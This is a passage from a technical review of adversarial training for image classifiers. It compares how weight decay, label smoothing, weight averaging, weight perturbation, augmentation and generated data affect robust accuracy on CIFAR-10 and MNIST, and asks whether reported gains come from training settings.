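| 0.005 | – | – | – | 79.5% | 47.6% |

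In Pang's experiment, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 7.1 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The often quoted seven-point figure comes from this result. The gain under AutoAttack was 5.8 points, still larger than the gain from quadrupling the size of the network in Pang's comparison of architectures.

Pang and colleagues offer two reasons. With a small weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner, before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. To test whether this explained the whole effect, they moved the cuts for the two smaller values to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the run with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower, so the timing of the cuts cannot be the full explanation.

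Their second reason is that a suitable weight decay leaves wider margins. They mapped the network's predictions around individual images along two directions, one from a PGD attack and one random. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the region of correct predictions extended further from the image than with the smaller values. These maps illustrate the gain in robustness for a few images but don't show how weight decay produces it.

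Batch normalisation may explain why overfitting began before the scheduled learning-rate cut when weight decay was low, though Pang and colleagues did not test this. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. Small weights therefore don't in themselves make the network simpler, but they do make each update larger relative to the weights. With little weight decay, the weights grow and each update becomes relatively smaller, as if the learning rate had dropped.

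### Why two studies disagree

Gowal found that weight decay had almost no effect on robust accuracy between 0.0001 and 0.001, the range where Pang found the largest effect. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points, about the variation expected between runs. Both groups used SGD with a starting learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images and a first learning rate cut at epoch 100, so these settings cannot explain the difference.

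The timing of overfitting is a more likely reason. Gowal's networks reached their best checkpoint shortly after the second learning-rate cut, at epoch 150, whereas Rice's peaked shortly after the first. Something else in Gowal's training seems to have delayed overfitting, which would reduce the effect of weight decay. The groups used different software and slightly different networks. Gowal and colleagues also ran each setting twice and kept the run that did better on held-out images.

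Results from other training methods fit this explanation. For TRADES on a WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues gained two to three points under AutoAttack by raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, compared with 3.5 points for PGD training. They gained 1.1 points for single-step training, which lasted only 15 epochs and so left less time to overfit. The later section on published gains covers the implications for comparing methods.

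The disagreement matters little in practice, because a weight decay of 0.0005 was the best value tested in both studies. A value of 0.0001 is risky, since it did well in one setup and badly in the other.

### Values above 0.0005

The best weight decay may be slightly higher than 0.0005. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2023) searched a grid of values for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and found 0.00089 best. Gowal's network lost only 0.4 points at 0.001, but at 0.005 it lost 3.2 points of robust accuracy and more than five points of clean accuracy.

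Much larger weight decay values stop robust overfitting by preventing the network from learning. Rice and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 5 on a PreActResNet-18. At the high end, robust accuracy was the same on training and test images throughout the run, but it levelled off at a low value. At the best setting in their search, the best checkpoint reached 53.6% robust accuracy, about the same as with early stopping alone. The final network was much worse, at 44.8% in one of the paper's tables and 48.6% in another, so weight decay in this range did not replace early stopping.

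Ghiasi and colleagues saw the same trade-off. With small weight decay values, the loss on attacked held-out images rose late in training. Large values prevented this rise, but the loss on the training images stayed high. Some overfitting remained even at 0.00089, so no fixed value in their grid both allowed a good fit to the data and prevented overfitting.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues proposed changing λ at every update so that the pull from weight decay stays in proportion to the pull from the data:

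λ(t) = c · ‖∇L(t)‖ / ‖w(t)‖

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the attacked batch, and c is a constant that replaces λ as the setting to tune. In the CIFAR-10 experiments c was 0.022, so the length of the decay term λw is 2.2% of the length of the gradient. If the weights have length 10 and the gradient has length 0.5, λ is 0.022 × 0.5/10, or 0.0011. If the gradient doubles, λ doubles. A light running average smooths λ between updates. The method adds almost no computation.

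Fixed weight decay weakens as the weights shrink. Adaptive weight decay stays strong while the gradient is large and weakens when the gradient is close to zero. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that this keeps training out of steep minima early on. The final weight norm of their adaptive network was one fifth that of the network trained with the best fixed value.

The adaptive network had 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.2% for the fixed one. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 87.1% compared with 84.3%. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many values for the fixed version.

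However, 45.2% is a low baseline. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% with the same architecture and a fixed weight decay of 0.0005, so the adaptive method only brought the network to a level already reached without it. The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of the shortfall. Ghiasi and colleagues used a cosine schedule, and when Gowal and colleagues switched from sudden cuts to a cosine schedule, their network dropped to 47.5%. Ghiasi and colleagues also used seven attack steps instead of ten and trained on 45,000 images. Adaptive weight decay may therefore mainly compensate for a recipe that overfits. Testing it with sudden learning-rate cuts would show whether it also improves a better recipe.

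Adaptive weight decay did better when combined with ASAM, an optimiser that computes each update at nearby weights with a higher loss, which favours flat regions. A WRN-32-10 trained this way for 100 epochs reached 54.0% under AutoAttack and 88.6% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues tested the parts separately on a WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy was 22.5% with a fixed weight decay, 26.4% with ASAM and a retuned fixed value, 27.2% with adaptive weight decay, and 29.5% with adaptive weight decay and ASAM together. The benefits of the two methods seem to overlap, since the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, but using both was better than using either alone.

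### Label smoothing

Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. Label smoothing lowers this target and divides the remainder among the other classes. With a smoothing of 0.2, the target for the correct class is about 0.8. This suits adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where networks classify only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly and so should not assign probabilities near 1 to their predictions.

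Pang and colleagues tried four degrees of smoothing.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6% | 48.5% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 48.8% | 56.9% | 52.7% |
| 0.2 | 54.2% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 54.3% | 49.2% | 57.6% | 52.7% |
| 0.4 | 54.1% | 48.8% | 57.6% | 52.7% |

Label smoothing of 0.2 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 0.8 points, with no loss of clean accuracy. On the larger network, PGD-10 accuracy kept rising as smoothing increased to 0.4, but AutoAttack accuracy did not.

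This difference illustrates the main worry about label smoothing, gradient masking. Smoothing discourages large gaps between the class scores, which can make the gradients of the cross-entropy loss less useful to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. Pang and colleagues checked their ResNet-18 with 1,000-step PGD attacks on two losses. Raising smoothing from 0 to 0.4 increased accuracy by 0.7 points under the cross-entropy attack, but lowered it by 0.1 points under an attack that directly reduced the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one. Smoothing of 0.2 increased accuracy under both attacks, by 0.6 and 0.4 points respectively. In these runs, mild smoothing therefore seems to improve robustness slightly, while the gain from stronger smoothing seems to be only apparent.

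Even the small improvement is uncertain. Gowal and colleagues tried five smoothing values between 0.01 and 0.2 and saw no clear trend. Their results ranged from 50.3% at 0.1 to 51.3% at 0.2, compared with 50.8% without smoothing.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights follow the first at a distance. After each update, the copy θ′ moves slightly towards the current weights θ:

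θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Training continues on θ as before, and only the finished classifier uses the averaged weights θ′. Storing θ′ takes extra memory, but the method needs no additional attack steps. With τ at 0.9975, the average covers roughly the last 400 updates, or about one epoch of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128.

Gowal and colleagues found that values of τ up to 0.975 made no difference to robust accuracy, while 0.995 raised it from 50.8% to 52.1% and 0.9975 raised it to 52.3%. The gain of 1.5 points is several times the variation between runs. *FastAT Benchmark* reports a much larger gain for PGD training, of about six points.

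Averaging also makes it easier to choose a checkpoint. In Gowal's runs, the averaged network's robust accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so choosing a checkpoint somewhat early or late made little difference. It declined after that, so averaging does not replace early stopping.

Gowal and colleagues combined averaging with TRADES and SiLU activations. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-20 trained this way reached 56.9% under AutoAttack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a WRN-28-10 reached 96.3%, compared with 88.5% for Mądry's much smaller network. They did not test the components separately on MNIST, so it is unknown how much averaging contributed there.

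### Perturbing the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang drew a more direct remedy from their measurements of flatness. If overfitted networks sit where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, training can include that change. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images. Each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD on the batch of images as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss. Call this change v.
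3. At the shifted weights w + v, compute the gradient for an ordinary training update.
4. Apply that update and subtract v again.

The update is w ← (w + v) − η∇L(w + v) − v, where η is the learning rate. In each layer, the norm of v can be at most a fraction γ of the norm of the weights. The limit must be relative because layers differ in scale. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have norm 10 can move by at most 0.05.

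The method takes one more forward and backward pass per batch, which added about 8% to training time. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 for a PreActResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | With AWP, best | With AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
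| SVHN | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) cut the drop in robust accuracy late in training from more than eight points to less than one. It also raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 2.6 points, which neither weight decay nor early stopping did in the same comparison. Under AutoAttack, the gain for a WRN-34-10 was smaller, from 52.6% to 54.0%, and clean accuracy fell by half a point. Adding AWP to TRADES raised robust accuracy for the same architecture from 53.1% to 56.2%.

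The direction of the change to the weights is essential. Random changes of the same size had no effect, and random changes large enough to flatten the loss made the network hard to train. The size matters too. Values of γ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well for both PGD training and TRADES. At 0.02, the loss was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images.

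*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) concludes that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Small changes to the weights somewhat improved the best robust accuracy, while larger ones reduced it markedly, apparently because the network had to use capacity to resist them. The conclusion is consistent with the CIFAR-10 figures above, where AWP added 10.3 points at the last checkpoint and 2.6 at the best. With early stopping, the gain is likely to be closer to 2.6 points.

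The effects of AWP and weight averaging may also overlap. Both lead to flatter regions of the loss, and under strong attacks AWP improved PGD training by 1.4 points and averaging by 1.5. Gowal and colleagues expected combining AWP with their own recipe to bring further improvement, but suspected that averaging already had a similar effect. Averaging takes less computation to try first, since it adds no attack steps and leaves the training updates unchanged.

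## Preprocessing, augmentation and extra training data

Researchers also choose how to rescale the training images, how to vary them during training and how many to use. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the number of training images has affected robust accuracy more than any change in attack, optimiser or weight decay.

### Rescaled pixels and the units of the budget

Most classifiers rescale their inputs to have a mean near zero and a similar spread, which usually makes training easier. Mądry and colleagues used per-image standardisation on CIFAR-10, which subtracts the image's mean μ from every pixel and divides the result by the image's standard deviation σ. Fixed channel normalisation, the other common form, uses the same mean and standard deviation for each colour channel across all images.

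Both rescalings have the form (x − μ)/σ, so a change of δ to a raw pixel becomes δ/σ after rescaling. The perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031, has no single value in rescaled units because it depends on σ.

| Rescaling | σ | 8/255 in rescaled units |
|---|---|---|
| Per image, low-contrast image | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Per image, high-contrast image | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Fixed constants for CIFAR-10 | about 0.25 | about 0.13 |

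If an attack uses the same budget for every standardised image, it can change the original pixel values more in some images than in others. A budget of 0.125 rescaled units lets the attacker move a pixel by 3.2 colour values in the low-contrast image and by 9.6 in the high-contrast one. The resulting robust accuracy isn't comparable with a published figure for 8/255.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to make the rescaling the first layer of the network. The attack then receives pixels from 0 to 1, clips them to the budget and the valid range in those units, and computes its gradient through the rescaling. If the rescaling constants are fixed, an attack on the rescaled image gives the same result, provided the code converts the budget, the step size and the valid range for each channel. The results match because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and dividing by a positive constant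 does not change that sign.

With per-image standardisation, μ and σ change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient has to pass through the rescaling. For instance, brightening every pixel by 8/255 raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the standardised image unchanged. An attack that treats μ and σ as constants misses this effect. The effect gives the network little protection, since an attacker can still change the image's 3,072 values in many other ways. Mądry and colleagues did not report a network trained without standardisation, so their results don't show whether it affects robust accuracy.

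### Thresholds on MNIST

Researchers often feed MNIST images to the network without rescaling. Most of the pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and with a perturbation budget of 0.3, an attacker cannot raise a black pixel above 0.3 or lower a white one below 0.7. A unit that responds only to values above 0.5 therefore still outputs zero for a black pixel under attack.

Each of the three working filters in the first layer of Mądry's robust MNIST network computes ReLU(αx − β) for a pixel x, with its own constants α and β, so the next layer receives three copies of the image with different thresholds. If α is 2 and β is 1, the output is zero up to x = 0.5, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot affect the output through any pixel below 0.2.

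The later layers also differed from those of an ordinary network. The second layer had fewer large weights, and the output layer strongly favored some classes over others regardless of the input. A second robust network, trained from different random initial weights, favored classes in a very similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some classes are easy to attack and that the network learns to predict them less readily.

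They also tried building these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image. Thresholds can be an effective part of a defence on MNIST, but they are not enough by themselves.

Thresholding helps much less on CIFAR-10 because its pixel values spread across the whole range. Many pixels lie within 8/255 of any threshold, so the attacker can push them across it.

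### The same task with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how much these differences in pixel values matter. They made MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more binary, while keeping the images recognisable. They trained new networks on each version with the same settings and tested them on the same version.

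To smooth MNIST, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which gives the digits soft grey edges. To saturate CIFAR-10, they applied this formula to every pixel value:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. Larger values of p push pixels towards 0 or 1, and smaller values pull them towards grey. A pixel at 0.6 moves to 0.72 at p = 4 and to 0.91 at p = 16.

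| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 3 pixels | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
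| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Ordinary training gave nearly the same clean accuracy on every version in the table, so the tasks seem to be about equally hard without an attacker. But robust accuracy varied by 15 points on MNIST and 46 points on CIFAR-10. At p = 16, the attack rarely changed the network's prediction, and almost all the remaining errors were on images that the network also misclassified without an attack.

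These robust accuracies were measured with PGD alone, using 40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, so gradient masking may inflate some of them. The evidence for rounded MNIST is stronger because Ding and colleagues also used a training method that proves an upper bound on the error under any attack. The bound was 3.0% on rounded MNIST, compared with 37.7% on the original digits.

Ding and colleagues treated each version as a new dataset and applied the budget after the transformation, so their result does not mean that saturating images before classifying them makes a network robust. An attacker who can change the raw pixels acts before the transformation. At p = 8, raw values of 0.49 and 0.52 become 0.31 and 0.72, so a change within the 8/255 budget becomes thirteen times larger.

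### Why the pixel values matter

A synthetic task in the same paper shows how robust accuracy can change when clean accuracy does not. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the label depends only on whether one particular value exceeds 0.5, the best classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can fool it only when that value lies within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of 6.3% of images.

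Now suppose the label depends on whether all the values add up to more than 1,536. The best classifier again makes no mistakes on clean images. But the sum has a standard deviation of only 16, and an attacker who moves every value by 8/255 can shift it by about 95, so almost every image is vulnerable. The general bound that Ding and colleagues proved guarantees that at least 92% of images are vulnerable.

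Real images are not uniformly random, so the example shows only that such a difference is possible. Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the real datasets. One was that pixels near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, because the altered value must stay in the valid range. But letting the attack leave that range did not remove the differences between versions.

The distance between classes, which grows as pixels move towards the extremes, correlated with robust accuracy but did not determine it. Even when they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until the classes were as far apart as in MNIST smoothed over three pixels, robust accuracy was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the rounded ones.

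Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power, barely changed the clean accuracy of ordinary networks but greatly changed robust accuracy after PGD training. Ordinary differences in photography could therefore affect a robustness test. Robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, was 65.3% at MNIST's perturbation budget. Reducing the pictures to their outlines raised robust accuracy to 86.6%, but lowered clean accuracy after ordinary training from 92.7% to 88.3%. A high score on MNIST may therefore be due as much to its black and white pixels as to the training method.

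### Crops, flips and CutMix

Ding and colleagues also varied the number of training images. On MNIST, robust accuracy on test images stopped improving at about 27,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising when they used the whole training set, which suggests that 50,000 images are too few.

Augmentation adds variety to those images by altering them at random each time they appear. The usual crops and flips on CIFAR-10 add a four-pixel border to each image, cut out a random square of the original size and mirror it half the time. This gives 162 versions of each image, and the label is still correct for all of them. Mirroring is unsuitable for MNIST because it would turn most digits into shapes that are not digits.

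In a 2020 study, Rice and colleagues tested two stronger forms of augmentation: cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Neither was significantly better than early stopping.

Rebuffi and colleagues got a better result in 2021 by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Their best augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a patch from a frog photograph covers a quarter of a truck photograph, the label becomes 75% truck and 25% frog. A WRN-70-16 trained this way reached 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images. Gowal and colleagues had reached 57.2% with the same architecture in 2020, also with weight averaging, so CutMix probably accounts for most of the 2.9-point gain.

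### Unlabelled photographs and generated images

Extra images raised robust accuracy more than augmentation did. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar unlabeled photographs, and ran adversarial training on both sets together. Some of the classifier's labels were wrong, but the benefit of the extra variety outweighed the errors.

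Later work replaced photographs with images from diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's training images can generate any number of new images. RobustBench does not count these as extra data because the model was trained on no other photographs.

The table gives the main results, which come from Carmon et al. (2019), Gowal et al. (2020, 2021), Rebuffi et al. (2021) and Wang et al. (2023).

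| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | none | WRN-70-16 | 57.2% |
| 2020 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | WRN-70-16 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | none, with CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 60.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated, with CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 66.1% |
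| 2023 | 50 million generated by a better model | WRN-70-16 | 70.7% |

The two 2020 rows are the most direct comparison because they come from the same study, and they differ by almost nine points. The 2023 result was 4.6 points higher than the best 2021 result and used half as many generated images, so image quality seems to matter as well as quantity. Other settings also changed between studies.

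Small networks also benefit from generated images. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million of them in 2021 reached 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about ten points more than Pang's ResNet-18, which was trained without them.

Images generated by a model trained on only 50,000 images can be useful extra training data, probably because they make memorisation harder. A network that sees each generated image only once or twice has little chance to memorise it. In Ding's experiments on the original CIFAR-10 images, increasing the width factor of a 28-layer network from 1 to 4 raised robust accuracy on training images from 50% to 90%, but lowered it on test images from 45.5% to 43.2%.

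### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and the number and quality of training images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. In nearly all runs, they used each image only once to isolate the benefit of each new image.

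They generated the images with seven generator settings that produced different image quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means better generated images. One diffusion model had an FID of 35.5 with five denoising steps and 1.8 with twenty.

With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, they fitted the test loss by

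L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on FID, so poor images slow the improvement and raise the final loss. The fitted curve predicted the loss well for two generator settings left out of the fit, but a simple dependence on FID fitted the worst images poorly.

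According to the fit, the best network size and number of images grow at nearly the same rate when the images are good. With ten times as much compute, the network should have about three times as many weights and train on about three times as many images. When the images are poor, more of the compute should go into network size.

By this measure, the best earlier model, Wang's 2023 WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for Wang's model. They also estimate from their fits that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute, which is worthwhile if the network will classify many images.

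### The predicted ceiling near 90%

The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect images and unlimited compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The estimate extends the curve far beyond the experiments, and the ceiling depends partly on the choice of equation. The constant E allows for a loss that never goes away. A simpler power law without this constant, fitted to one set of images, predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of about 0.56 in the other fits for the same images. The data from feasible runs therefore leave some doubt about where the curve levels off, or whether it does.

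They tested people to get independent evidence. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without the attack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images, and then the originals. On average, they classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

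Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. They counted an image as valid if two of four classifiers (three people and GPT-4) got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, the object had become too unclear to recognise.

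A perturbation of up to 8/255 can apparently change what a 32×32-pixel image depicts. This happens more readily when the attacked network is robust, because the attack then has to add visible features of another class instead of patterns that only affect a non-robust network. Part of the remaining robust error may therefore be due to a flaw in the test. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

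The agreement at 90% is still weaker evidence than it looks. Three researchers are a small sample, and some of these images were hard to recognise even before the attack, though accuracy on the originals was much higher. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.5% is not a human robust accuracy in the usual sense. A different network would lead to different altered images and perhaps a different limit.

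### The best result on CIFAR-10

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is still the strongest well-tested result in the 2026 rankings. The table compares their recipe with Pang's default for WRN-34-10.

| Setting | Pang and colleagues, 2020 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10, ReLU | WRN-94-16, SiLU |
| Images | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 300 million generated, plus CIFAR-10 |
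| Images processed, with repeats | 5.5 million | 500 million |
| Loss | ordinary adversarial training | TRADES, penalty weight 5 |
| Training attack | 10 steps of 2/255 | 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD, Nesterov momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, with two sudden cuts | 0.1, with a cosine decline |
| Batch size | 128 | 2,048 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
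| Weight averaging | none | τ = 0.995 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 93.7% |
| AutoAttack | 52.2% | 73.7% |

Both recipes use the same training attack, weight decay and starting learning rate. They differ most in their data and network size. Each batch in the 2024 recipe contains one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images. The real photographs may not be essential, since another of Bartoldson's networks reached 71.7% using generated images alone.

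Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and found that it fell as the dataset grew, from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million. Someone who copies the recipe with less data will therefore probably need to retune the learning rate. The rate does not follow the linear scaling rule, which would raise it to 1.6 for batches of 2,048.

Extra data has also reduced the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry's wide network by almost eight points. Bartoldson's network is about two points below the 95.3% to 96.0% that Bunzel lists for ordinary WideResNets.

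MeanSparse takes Bartoldson's trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. This raises the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second because an attack adapted to the operation lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. That is 0.6 points below the network without the operation, so the apparent gain probably comes from gradient masking.

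In *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) propose a preprocessing method that adds random noise to each image and then applies a filter that smooths it while preserving edges. They report that the method, combined with adversarial training, ranks second under AutoAttack and third overall. This result calls for caution because the method is randomised, and according to RobustBench's guidelines, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

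## Whether published gains come from the method or the settings

Papers that propose a new training method usually report that it beats plain PGD training or TRADES by one or two percentage points of robust accuracy. Changing the weight decay or stopping time can make a larger difference than that, so some of these gains may come from the settings. The best-documented case is the comparison between TRADES and PGD training, whose result has reversed twice.

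### Two reversals between TRADES and PGD training

For each image, TRADES minimises

loss on the clean image + β × KL(predictions on the clean image, predictions on the attacked image)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The weight β, often 6, controls how heavily that difference is penalized.

The 2019 paper that introduced TRADES reported that it clearly outperformed PGD training. In early 2020, Rice and colleagues found PGD training slightly better, and later that year Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES was again the better method. In the slides for a 2021 conference talk, Pang and colleagues compared the three results and concluded that none of them was wrong, because the weight decays differed. The 2019 comparison used 0.0002 for both methods. Rice's used 0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for PGD training, and Gowal's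 used 0.0005 for both.

Pang and colleagues had trained each method at both values, and their results show both reversals in a single set of experiments. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Weight decay, TRADES | Weight decay, PGD training | WRN-34-10, TRADES | WRN-34-10, PGD training | WRN-34-20, TRADES | WRN-34-20, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 50.9% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
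| 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 50.9% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 53.8% | 52.2% | 54.2% | 53.3% |

Weight decay probably explains only part of the difference between Rice's and Gowal's results, because Rice tested with PGD and Gowal used stronger attacks, under which TRADES does relatively better. On Pang's WRN-34-20, with a weight decay of 0.0005 for both methods, TRADES beat PGD adversarial training by 1.0 points under AutoAttack but trailed it by 0.2 points under PGD-10.

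Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. They trained a WRN-28-4 three times with each method, using the same recipe for all methods, with a weight decay of 0.0005.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.9% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.4% | 53.1% | 49.9% |

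PGD training ranks first under 20-step PGD but third under AutoAttack. Raising the penalty weight β from 3 to 9 increases AutoAttack accuracy by 2.4 points, which is three times the best TRADES network's lead over PGD training.

Even TRADES' remaining lead over PGD training under strong attacks may come partly from settings. In Gowal's experiments, raising the perturbation budget of PGD training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 cut that lead from 1.1 points to 0.1, and PGD training still had slightly higher clean accuracy. Larger budgets did not help TRADES in the same way, perhaps because its penalty already trades clean accuracy for robustness. With 500,000 extra images, however, the larger budget closed only about a third of the gap.

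### Retraining TRADES with a higher weight decay

Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES in six pairs of runs, with the two weight decays as the only difference within each pair. The third column shows the batch-normalisation mode during the training attack, and the last three columns refer to AutoAttack accuracy.

| Network | Budget | Mode | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain (points) |
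|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | training | 51.5% | 53.5% | 2.0 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | evaluation | 51.9% | 54.6% | 2.8 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | training | 50.9% | 53.8% | 2.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | evaluation | 51.5% | 53.8% | 2.3 |
| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | training | 51.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | evaluation | 50.6% | 54.4% | 3.8 |

These gains were large by the standards of the time. Pang and colleagues compared their networks with the six leading models on the AutoAttack ranking that used no extra data. Those six, including the original TRADES model, scored 52.8% to 53.7%. The retrained TRADES networks scored 53.9% to 54.4%, so changing one setting put a 2019 method ahead of the newer ones.

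The effect seems smaller when compared with the original TRADES model. That model, a WRN-34-10 trained with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and a weight decay of 0.0002, scored 53.1%. Pang's retraining with the same listed settings scored 51.9%. The higher weight decay gained 1.2 points over the original model, less than half of the 2.8-point gain in the table.

The learning-rate schedule may explain the shortfall. The original code first cuts the learning rate 25 epochs earlier than Pang's default schedule does. If the retrained TRADES networks followed that default, those with low weight decay may have begun to overfit before the cut, as Pang's PGD-trained networks did. Some of the apparent benefit of higher weight decay would then come from a schedule that suits 0.0005 better than 0.0002.

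### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same recipe give different networks because the initial weights, the order of the images and the random starts of the attack all change. The table gives the standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs in three studies.

| Study | Network and dataset | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
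| Liu and colleagues | LeNet, MNIST at a budget of 0.4 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues, ten runs | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 |
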